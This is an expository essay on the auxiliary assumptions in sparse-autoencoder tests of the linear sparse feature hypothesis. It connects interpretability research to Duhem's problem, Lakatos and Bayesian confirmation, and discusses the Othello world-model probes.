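# Auxiliary assumptions in tests of the linear sparse feature hypothesis

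## The hypothesis and the sparse autoencoder

The linear sparse feature hypothesis is the conjecture that the numbers inside a neural network at any moment are a sum of a few directions, each representing one property of the input. It also holds that the network draws these directions from a set larger than its number of dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal workings, mostly test the hypothesis with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small separate networks that learn a set of directions from examples. An SAE experiment also depends on the experimenter's choice of layer, number of directions, degree of sparsity, training procedure and measure of success. A poor choice of any of these can spoil the result even if the hypothesis is true. The test therefore assumes that the choices are suitable, and philosophers of science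 call such extra premises auxiliary assumptions.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers that it revises in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer is the model's activation there. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the central list is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a running total, which at any layer equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the blocks up to that layer have added. These are either attention blocks, which move information between tokens, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which transform the information at a single token.

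The residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, has 512 numbers per token. These numbers form an activation, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length one, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

Individual neurons, one per coordinate, turn out to be poor units, although they are the most obvious directions to look at. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and look instead for features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", that the network represents somewhere in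 the space, not necessarily along a neuron.

The definition of a feature is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They found "any function of the input" too broad and "any property that humans understand" too narrow, since a network may use properties nobody has thought of. They worked with a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. It also gives experimenters no list of features to check their results against.

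### Three claims that can fail separately

Write x for an activation with m numbers in it. The hypothesis is that

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where b is a constant offset, each d is a direction that stays the same for every input, and each coefficient a is the strength of one feature on the input at hand. Three claims sit inside this line.

Linearity is the claim that the directions are fixed and that features combine by addition. A feature may be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text, since only the step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear, as Elhage and colleagues stress. The claim would be false of a feature whose direction changed with its value, or of two features whose combined effect differed from the sum of their separate contributions. A strong version of the claim covers all concepts, and a weak one covers some. The equation alone excludes nothing,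 because the m neuron axes satisfy it for any activations. It excludes something only once the coefficients have to be features, and few of them.

The sparsity claim is that only a few features are active on any one input, so nearly all the coefficients are zero. The intuition is that most properties are rare. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. A layer in which thousands of features were active on every token could still be linear, but it would not be sparse. The hypothesis does not specify how many active features count as few, which causes problems later.

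Superposition is the claim that a network has more feature directions (n) than dimensions (m). Only m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, but the number that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with m, which makes superposition possible. A network might still have linear, sparse features without superposition, and polysemantic neurons do not rule this out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the simplest case, in which two features lie on two perpendicular neuron axes. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the directions are still perpendicular. Barez and colleagues add that SAEs can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. A successful SAE is therefore better evidence that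 features are linear and sparse than that they are in superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small case shows what superposition costs. Put three features A, B and C into a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and let their strengths be zero or positive. The dot product between any two of the directions is −½. To read the strength of A, take the dot product of the activation with A's direction:

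reading of A = a_A − ½a_B − ½a_C

The first term is the signal. The other two are interference, the contribution of B and C to a measurement meant for A. A common remedy is to pass each measurement through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

| True strengths (A, B, C) | Raw readings | After ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | exact |
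| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | right features, half strength |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | B missing |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | everything missing |

Shi and colleagues work through the top and bottom rows, and the middle two follow by the same arithmetic. When only one feature is active, three features fit into two dimensions without loss. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with no active features, so no method can tell the two apart.

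In the rows with two active features, the activation still determines the feature strengths, because every point in the plane other than the origin can be built in exactly one way from at most two of the three directions with positive strengths. A procedure that searched for that combination would return 1 and 1, or 1 and 0.4. A single linear reading followed by a ReLU cannot do so in general. A feature can therefore be present in an activation and recoverable in principle, but still be measured incorrectly because of the method used to read it.

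Elhage and colleagues did not invent the idea of superposition, but they gave what they believed to be the first unambiguous demonstration of features in superposition in a neural network. They generated artificial feature strengths, each of them zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1, and trained a small network to squeeze n of these numbers into m dimensions and get them back. With a for the list of feature strengths and W for a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, the network computes

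x = Wa, then a′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

and training minimises the squared difference between a and a′, weighted by how important each feature is. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on S. When features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a perpendicular axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

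Their analysis of the loss explains why. Storing a feature lowers the loss, but each overlap between two feature directions adds a penalty that grows with the square of their dot product. In the linear network, this penalty always cancels the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no penalty when only one feature is active, which is usually the case when the data are sparse. The experiment shows only that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They put sparse features, and more features than dimensions, into the data by hand, and wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks.

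### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

If a trained network does store features this way, the task is to get the directions back from the activations alone. This is sparse dictionary learning, a problem that neuroscientists and statisticians had studied since the 1990s. An SAE is a cheap approximate method for it. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into the strengths of F latents, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an activation:

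fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Training adjusts the encoder weights w and c, the offset b and the directions d. The set of F directions is the dictionary. The second equation has the same form as the hypothesis, with learned latents in the place of true features. Training minimises the average, over a large sample of activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_F(x))

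The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Papers often convert it into the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains. The second term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations times a coefficient λ that the experimenter sets. It pushes the latents' activations towards zero, and many become exactly zero. The goal is a low L0, the average number of latents with a nonzero activation on an input, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so the L1 penalty is used instead. A larger λ generally lowers L0 and raises the reconstruction error.

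An SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its directions to match. To prevent this, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fix the length of each direction at one, while Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

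Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms but chose the SAE, which has a simple encoder, over stronger methods for two reasons. The SAE scales to billions of examples, and a stronger method might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. The second reason relies on an assumption about how networks access information in their own activations, and the two middle rows of the table above show the possible downside of relying on it.

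All three claims are built into the design of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, explain that the linear decoder reflects linearity and that a dictionary with more directions than dimensions reflects superposition. The penalty adds sparsity. An SAE will therefore produce a linear, sparse, oversized description of almost anything it is trained on, so the quality of that description might be evidence for the hypothesis, but its existence is not.

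### From 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Lee Sharkey and co-workers built artificial activations from known sparse features and found that an SAE could recover them if the L1 coefficient was in a suitable middle range. Even the first positive result therefore depended on an auxiliary condition. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to the residual streams of two Pythia models in September 2023. In October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied it to the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. Some of those latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and the researchers could steer the model's output by changing them.

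By 2026 SAEs were a standard tool, but researchers disagreed about what their results show. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies, covering uses such as multilingual analysis, document retrieval, classification and the control of model behaviour. They separate four questions that authors often conflate: whether an SAE recovers the true underlying structure, whether people can interpret its latents, whether the latents reflect computations that the model performs, and whether they are useful for a task. A positive answer to one does not imply a positive answer to the others. The evidence on usefulness is mixed. In a benchmark for controlling the language in which a model answers, a simple direction computed from average activations scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart 42.3. But Lamsiyah and colleagues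 point out that the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE itself, because the two selected settings intervened at different layers. Barez and colleagues regard linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result that gives further reason to doubt the evaluations. SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures.

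### From the hypothesis to a prediction

Cunningham and colleagues give the plainest account of the reasoning behind an SAE experiment. They suppose that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown true feature directions. A good dictionary then has a learned direction approximately equal to each true direction, and they predict that an SAE trained on the activations will learn such a dictionary.

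The hypothesis alone does not entail this, because the loss measures only the reconstruction error and the sum of activations, not whether latents match true features. In the earlier example of three features in the plane, when A and B are both active with strength 1, the activation is an arrow of length one pointing exactly away from C. An SAE with a spare latent can place it along that arrow and rebuild the activation with that latent alone, for a sparsity penalty of λ. The true description needs two latents and has a penalty of 2λ. If A and B often occur together, the loss is lower with a latent that corresponds to no single feature. The prediction therefore fails in this example even though linearity, sparsity and superposition all hold.

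The hypothesis yields the prediction only with added assumptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues name several when they discuss a researcher who fails to find a grammatical feature: the fault may lie in the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoding procedure. The added assumptions follow, in the order in which they enter an experiment.

1. *Layer and data.* The features in question exist in the activations at the chosen site, and the training text makes them active often enough to learn. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is cheaper to process than the MLP layer and partly because they expected abstract features there. That was a reasoned guess, and they presented it as one.

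2. *Dictionary size.* The number of latents suits the number of features, which nobody knows. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. Cunningham and colleagues used only twice as many latents as dimensions in their main comparison of interpretability.

3. *Sparsity setting and activation function.* The SAE has about as many latents active on an input as there are features present, and the rule that decides which latents fire does not distort the result. (ReLU is one such rule among several.) With an L1 coefficient of 5, Templeton and colleagues had fewer than 300 latents active per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. They had little confidence that their training loss, with this coefficient, was the best proxy for quality. For the rule that keeps a fixed number k of latents, Lee and colleagues observe that theory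 offers no ground for choosing k.

4. *Optimizer and encoder.* Training found a good solution and did not stall in a bad one, and a one-step encoder is able to compute the right strengths. The first half is plainly untrue of some large runs. In the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents, which never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, was about 2% for the dictionary of 1 million, 35% for 4 million and 65% for 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had nearer 12 million working latents.

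5. *Evaluation.* The score that the experimenter reports tracks whether latents match features. In a language model nobody can check the match directly, so researchers use substitutes: reconstruction error, how well a written description predicts a latent's activity, the effect of editing a latent, performance on a task. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success comparable to the test loss in ordinary machine learning and found none that satisfied them.

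The fifth assumption caused difficulty from the start. Cunningham and colleagues scored their latents by having a language model describe each one and then predict its activity from the description. In the early layers, the latents scored far better than the alternatives. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, an older statistical method, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that either SAEs work less well in later layers or the automatic scoring copes badly with the more complex features there, but their data were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

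## Why a failed test does not say which assumption is false

Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether the SAEs or the scoring caused their weak results in later layers. Philosophers of science call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in 1906. It arises in any experiment whose prediction depends on other assumptions besides the hypothesis being tested. For example, an SAE may do worse than a linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels to read one chosen concept from activations, because the concept is not a sparse linear feature or because the SAE was too small to find it.

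### The logic of a failed prediction

Let H be the linear sparse feature hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions and R the predicted result. A failed test has this form:

If H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then R.

R does not occur.

Therefore H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are not all true.

This pattern of inference, modus tollens, is valid, but its conclusion is weak. H and five auxiliaries can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the failed test excludes only the one in which all six are true. H is true in 31 of the remaining 63.

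Duhem argues in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, only a group of hypotheses, and that they cannot tell from a failed prediction which one to change. His example is an experiment on polarized light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a polarized ray is parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced that two crossing beams should then produce alternating light and dark bands. No such bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

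But Wiener had also assumed that light consists of simple periodic vibrations at right angles to the ray, that their average kinetic energy measures the intensity of the light, and that a photographic plate records this intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's assumption is consistent with Wiener's result if potential energy measures the intensity instead. The false assumption could therefore have been the one about what measures intensity. Comparing an SAE with a probe relies on a similar assumption, that success at detecting a labelled concept measures whether the SAE has found the model's features.

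Duhem thought that physics was special in this respect. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of a spinal nerve control movement and the rear roots carry sensation can cut a front root, put his theory aside, and watch whether the body part stops moving but still feels. A physicist cannot put theory aside, because adjusting an instrument or interpreting a reading requires it. Duhem conceded that a physiologist who uses a thermometer relies on physical theory too. SAE research is an extreme case because the decoder and the penalty of an SAE are built on the hypothesis under test, whereas a thermometer depends on well-established physics.

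Pierre Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is located from symptoms that affect the whole body. He contrasted both with a watchmaker, who takes a stopped watch apart and examines each wheel. SAE researchers are somewhere in between. They can retrain with a larger dictionary while keeping the layer and the data the same, which is roughly the watchmaker's method, but they cannot directly examine a language model's true features.

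### How many assumptions are open to blame

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine made the much broader claim that experience tests the whole of science together, including mathematics and logic. He was arguing against the idea that some statements are true purely by virtue of meaning, so that no experience could count against them. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, if one makes drastic enough adjustments elsewhere.

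Textbooks often combine Duhem's and Quine's views as the Duhem–Quine thesis. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, separates them and mostly sides with Duhem. He argues that some laws can be refuted without auxiliary assumptions. For example, enough observed positions of a planet that do not lie on an ellipse would refute Kepler's first law. When auxiliary assumptions are necessary, the group tested together is still limited. The astronomers who compared Newton's theory with the orbit of Uranus used many assumptions, but Gillies notes that none were about bees collecting nectar. He agrees with Quine, however, that the group can include mathematics and logic, since Einstein changed the geometry of space along with the physics.

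On Duhem's view, researchers can investigate a bad score in an SAE experiment by checking a limited list of assumptions, such as the five groups about layer, dictionary, sparsity, training and evaluation. Quine's view sets no such limit, so a researcher could even blame the score on arithmetic.

Duhem thought that some choices from the list were more reasonable than others, and that scientists decide between them by "good sense", a judgement that goes beyond logic. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot could still have kept the theory without contradiction by changing his assumptions about the forces on the particles, as he had done before. He gave the theory up, and Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

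Good sense gives little guidance on which assumption to reject. Duhem admitted that it is vague and that rival camps each claim it for themselves. It can also lead to the wrong choice. Gillies points out that Duhem himself rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

### When no auxiliary can save the hypothesis

Quine's claim is also stronger than the logic supports. A failed test shows that H and the present auxiliaries are not all true. Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics, objected that this does not guarantee that there are other auxiliaries which, together with H, imply the observed result, unless trivial ones count.

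When an SAE loses to a probe, the linear sparse feature hypothesis (H) can always be saved by adding the assumption "if H is true, the SAE will lose to the probe." Together with H, this assumption implies the observed result, but nobody learns anything from adding it. An assumption with real content that also saves H may not exist. For example, someone who blames a small dictionary is claiming that the missing latent would appear at some larger size, and there may be no such size.

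Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Grünbaum and others misread Duhem, who denied that an experiment can conclusively falsify an isolated hypothesis but did not claim that one can always save it. If Joy is right, the objection applies to Quine's version of the thesis but not to Duhem's, which is the one that matters for SAEs. On Duhem's version, a failed test does not yet refute H, but there is no guarantee that changing the auxiliary assumptions can save it.

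### Lakatos on legitimate repairs

Changing an auxiliary assumption may save a hypothesis from a failed test and still be a poor excuse. This was a serious difficulty for Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must be falsifiable. John Worrall observes that Duhem had explained the problem in detail some thirty years before Popper's work. Imre Lakatos, who wanted to improve on Popper, accepted that scientists protect the central claims of a research programme, which he called its hard core, by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it. In his view, a good adjustment predicts something new, beyond the failure that prompted it, and observation then bears out at least some of the prediction. He called such an adjustment progressive, and one that merely absorbs the failure degenerating.

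Gillies describes two episodes that illustrate the rule. In the first, in the 1840s, the observed orbit of Uranus did not match the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and changed the assumed number of planets. They used the discrepancy to calculate an unknown planet's mass and position, and in September 1846 astronomers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position.

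Mercury's orbit was also off. Its point of closest approach to the Sun advanced too fast, by about 41 seconds of arc per century according to an 1898 estimate. Le Verrier again postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, this time inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity gave an advance of about 43 seconds without an extra planet. The earlier anomaly had looked similar but came from a false auxiliary assumption, whereas this one came from the main theory.

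Gershman (2019) cites the discovery of Neptune as a reason not to dismiss all ad hoc auxiliary assumptions, since some lead to discoveries. Similarly, a researcher might claim that an SAE did worse than the probe because its dictionary was too small, and predict, before retraining, that a larger dictionary will contain latents for this concept and for others equally rare in the training text. If those latents appear, the repair was progressive. If the researcher instead tries one setting after another until this one score improves, the improvement gives the hypothesis no additional support.

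The rule's weakness is that it gives a result late and is sometimes too lenient. Vulcan was as respectable a proposal as Neptune until people had looked for it. According to Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Lakatos conceded that any hard core can be defended "progressively" in this way. A good record of repairs counts in favour of the programme, but it does not show which assumption is false in any particular failure.

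### The Bayesian answer

Bayesian philosophers assign each hypothesis a probability, meaning a degree of belief, and calculate how a failed test should change it. Jon Dorling applied this approach to Duhem's problem in 1979, and Michael Strevens developed it further in 2001. A failed test lowers the probability that the hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions are all true, but it need not lower the probability of each one by the same amount.

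Dorling's example is the gradual apparent acceleration of the Moon. Laplace believed he had derived the observed rate from Newton's theory. Adams later found a mistake in the mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observed rate. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter. Dorling estimated that a typical astronomer of the time would have given the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. He treated the two as independent, so the prior of each combination is the product of the individual probabilities.

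| Newton's theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Relative chance of the observation | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to 0.4012. Cases where the theory is true account for 0.36 of that total, so the theory's probability after the failure is 0.36/0.4012, or about 0.897, almost what it was before. The probability of the auxiliary assumption drops from 0.6 to 0.003.

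Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reanalysed the case and found that the theory's higher prior probability played only a minor role in its survival. With the priors swapped, to 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, the theory still falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.067. The result depends mainly on the 0.02 in the third row, which reflects Dorling's estimate that hardly any serious rival of Newton's theory could account for the Moon's motion either. A theory loses more probability when its rivals predict the awkward result. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, when nearly every rival theory predicted a rise.

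### A worked example for sparse autoencoders

The same calculation works for an SAE test. Suppose that H has a prior of 0.70 and that each of five independent auxiliaries has a probability of 0.80. Suppose also that the test fails with probability 0.05 if H and all the auxiliaries are true, since a sound experiment can still fail by chance, and with probability 0.90 if any of them is false. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and readers can substitute their own.

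All five auxiliaries hold together with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If H is true, the chance of failure is therefore

0.33 × 0.05 + 0.67 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62

and if H is false it is 0.90. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H | failure) = (0.70 × 0.62) / (0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.62

(That 0.62 turns up twice is a coincidence.) The failure has cost the hypothesis eight percentage points, because the experiment would probably have failed anyway. With better auxiliaries the outcome is quite different:

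| Probability of each auxiliary | All five hold | H after one failure | Each auxiliary after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |

Most people would call an auxiliary with a probability of 0.80 fairly safe, yet when a test relies on five of them, its failure barely lowers the probability of H. With these numbers, each auxiliary has to reach about 0.90 before a failure makes H more likely false than true. The last column of the top row shows that each auxiliary loses only a few points, so the failure does not single out any of them, unlike in Dorling's case, where one auxiliary had to take all the blame.

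The example also assumes, generously, that the test has a 0.90 chance of failing whenever H is false, so a network without sparse linear features would rarely pass. Suppose instead that such a network is just as likely to pass as one with them, provided the auxiliaries hold. Then a failure leaves the probability of H at exactly 0.70, however probable the auxiliaries are. Even if each auxiliary has a probability of 0.99, the failure lowers only the probability that all five hold, from 0.95 to 0.52. This may be the situation for the scores on which, as Shi and colleagues report, barely trained SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones. If success on a score hardly depends on what the SAE has learned, failure on it is weak evidence about the network's features.

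### Where independence may fail

The figure of 0.33 assumes that the five auxiliaries are independent. If they were certain to hold or fail together, perhaps because one competent team had tuned everything, all five would hold with probability 0.80, and a failed test would lower the probability of H to 0.36. If improving one tended to make another less likely to hold, the joint probability could be far below 0.33. Dictionary size and training seem to be related in this second way. Templeton and colleagues' larger dictionaries had far more dead latents, so enlarging the dictionary made it more likely to be large enough but less likely to be well trained.

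The auxiliaries may also depend on H. For example, "the dictionary size suits the number of features" hardly makes sense for a network that has no sparse features. This dependence does not affect the result here, because the chance of failure is 0.90 whenever H is false, so only the probability of the auxiliaries *given* that H is true matters. Dorling thought that careful wording could make the auxiliary independent of H in all the realistic cases he had looked at.

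Dependence between experiments is the greater danger for anyone reading a literature full of failed tests. Suppose that researchers repeat a test with the same layer, dictionary, sparsity setting, training and score, so that the same auxiliaries are true or false each time. A second failure then lowers H only from 0.617 to 0.611. No number of further failures can bring it below about 0.61, the value that follows from learning for certain that H and the auxiliaries are not all true, and nothing else:

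0.70 × (1 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.70 × 0.33) ≈ 0.61

If the auxiliaries were independent from test to test, five failures would lower the probability of H to about 0.27. Real experiments lie between these extremes because they often change the model or the dictionary but keep the same kind of SAE and the same score.

### Objections to the Bayesian answer

Deborah Mayo denies that any of this solves Duhem's problem. She calls Dorling's case a homework problem in which one starts with the verdict scientists reached and finds degrees of belief that lead to it. Swapping the theory and the auxiliary in both the priors and the likelihoods would give the opposite verdict by the same theorem. To decide where the error lies, one must therefore decide which probabilities are right. Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods himself, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos, and considers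 Bayesianism more valuable for methodology than for reconstructing historical episodes.

Mayo's other complaint is more useful for SAE research. She argues that having positive grounds to think an auxiliary is false differs from merely being unable to rule it out. A posterior of 0.003 means that Dorling's auxiliary is almost certainly false, but Mayo thinks the Moon's motion alone justified only a suspicion that it was. In her view, researchers may not blame the theory until the auxiliary has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed an error if there were one. They also may not declare the auxiliary false without evidence that it is.

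A Bayesian can also represent mere suspicion, as in the top row of the SAE table, where each auxiliary ends at 0.74. But the calculation assumes the starting value of 0.80 and gives no way to check it. Mayo's remedy is to test the auxiliaries. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a similar position from Popper's side, arguing that auxiliaries can gain their own degrees of corroboration, which can then guide practice. Bayesians have reason to want the same experiments, since showing that a dictionary is large enough moves that auxiliary from 0.80 towards 0.99. The table shows how much such a change affects the result.

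### Auxiliaries as instruments

In *How to do things with theory*, the philosopher Corey Dethier argues that auxiliaries are mostly tools. A test needs them to be reliable for the task at hand, he says, and a false statement can be reliable in this way. He rejects the starting point used so far, which treats every auxiliary as a statement that is either true or false.

His main example is the eighteenth-century test of Newton's theory of gravity against that of Christiaan Huygens. The two theories implied different shapes for the Earth, and so different strengths of gravity at different latitudes. Experimenters measured these with pendulums that took one second for each swing, using the equation

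a = 4π² l / T²

where l is the length of the pendulum, T its period and a the acceleration due to gravity. The equation is false, because the period also depends on how wide the pendulum swings. For narrow swings the error is negligible, so Huygens told his experimenters to keep the swings small. If they had been treating the equation as simply true, that instruction would have had no point.

In population genetics, biologists who suspect that carrying two different versions of a gene is an advantage, as with sickle-cell anaemia, compare the real population with the Hardy–Weinberg model, which assumes an infinite population with no selection. If they are right, selection is at work and the model is false of the population they are studying. The model is still useful as a control because it gives the frequencies to expect without selection.

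Dethier calls a tool reliable if, for a given question, context and accurate data, it gives the correct answer with a probability above some threshold. He also puts reliability into Bayes' theorem. With r for "the instrument is reliable" and d for the data,

P(H | d) = P(r) × P(H | d, r) + P(not r) × P(H)

The last term leaves the prior unchanged, on the assumption that a broken instrument provides no information. Dethier admits that this is an idealization, because it matters how an instrument is broken.

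The formula also weights the two cases by the probability, before the result, that the set-up is reliable. This is correct only if the result does not change that probability. A failed SAE test lowers it, because unreliable set-ups fail more often. In the worked example, the probability that all the auxiliaries hold falls from 0.33 before the failure to 0.14 after it. Using 0.33 as the weight would put the probability of H at 0.51, whereas using 0.14 gives 0.62, which matches the direct calculation.

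Duhem's problem remains under the instrumental view, because a test depends on several tools working together. But Dethier thinks the tools are often easier to separate. Researchers can try a tool on another case where its performance is known, or use a different tool for the same task. Under this view, pointing to a false assumption is also no longer enough to excuse a failed test.

In the example of three features in the plane, the one-step encoder always got the strengths wrong when two features were active, but it still identified the right features when the two were equally strong. If a test checks only whether a feature is present, the false assumption could therefore explain a failure where the encoder missed the weaker feature, but not where the two were equally strong.

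## The choice of layer, training text and target feature

An SAE can only learn features that are present in the activations it receives, so a null result may mean that the experimenter read the wrong layer or used text in which the feature hardly occurs. The experimenter may also have defined the feature in a way that doesn't match what the network represents. The best-documented case of a wrong definition comes from linear probes, not SAEs, on a small network that plays the board game Othello.

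### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512 dimensions on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

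They tested whether the network represented the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

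Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy at the worst layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
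| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when s and t are equal. Suppose the activation contains s and t along two separate directions. A linear probe then computes

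us + vt + c

for some weights u and v and a constant c, and it has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases (s = t = 1 and s = t = −1) add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, although both ingredients are there in linear form. A nonlinear probe can combine them.

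This also roughly explains the size of the original failure. A game starts with 60 of the 64 squares empty and each move fills one, so about 47% of squares are empty on average. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed black or white at random on the rest would score about 73%, a little below the best linear scores in the two studies (75% and just under 80%).

### Why the new labels were a legitimate repair

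Anyone who tries enough labels will find some that a probe can fit, so the higher score alone would be weak evidence. The new probes were at least no more flexible than the old linear ones, since they had the same number of weights. An intervention provided stronger evidence. If the network uses the "mine" direction to represent ownership, adding that direction to its activations should make it predict moves as if an opponent's disc had changed sides.

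Nanda and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. In Lakatos's terms the repair was progressive, because the new labels led to a new prediction about the network's behaviour, and the prediction held. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that looked only at the current player's moves or only at the opponent's, as one would expect if the network sorts discs by owner.

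The intervention does not rule out a nonlinear description. Li and colleagues had edited the same network through their nonlinear probes and reduced the errors to 0.12. But their method needed several optimization steps for each edit, whereas adding a fixed direction worked about equally well.

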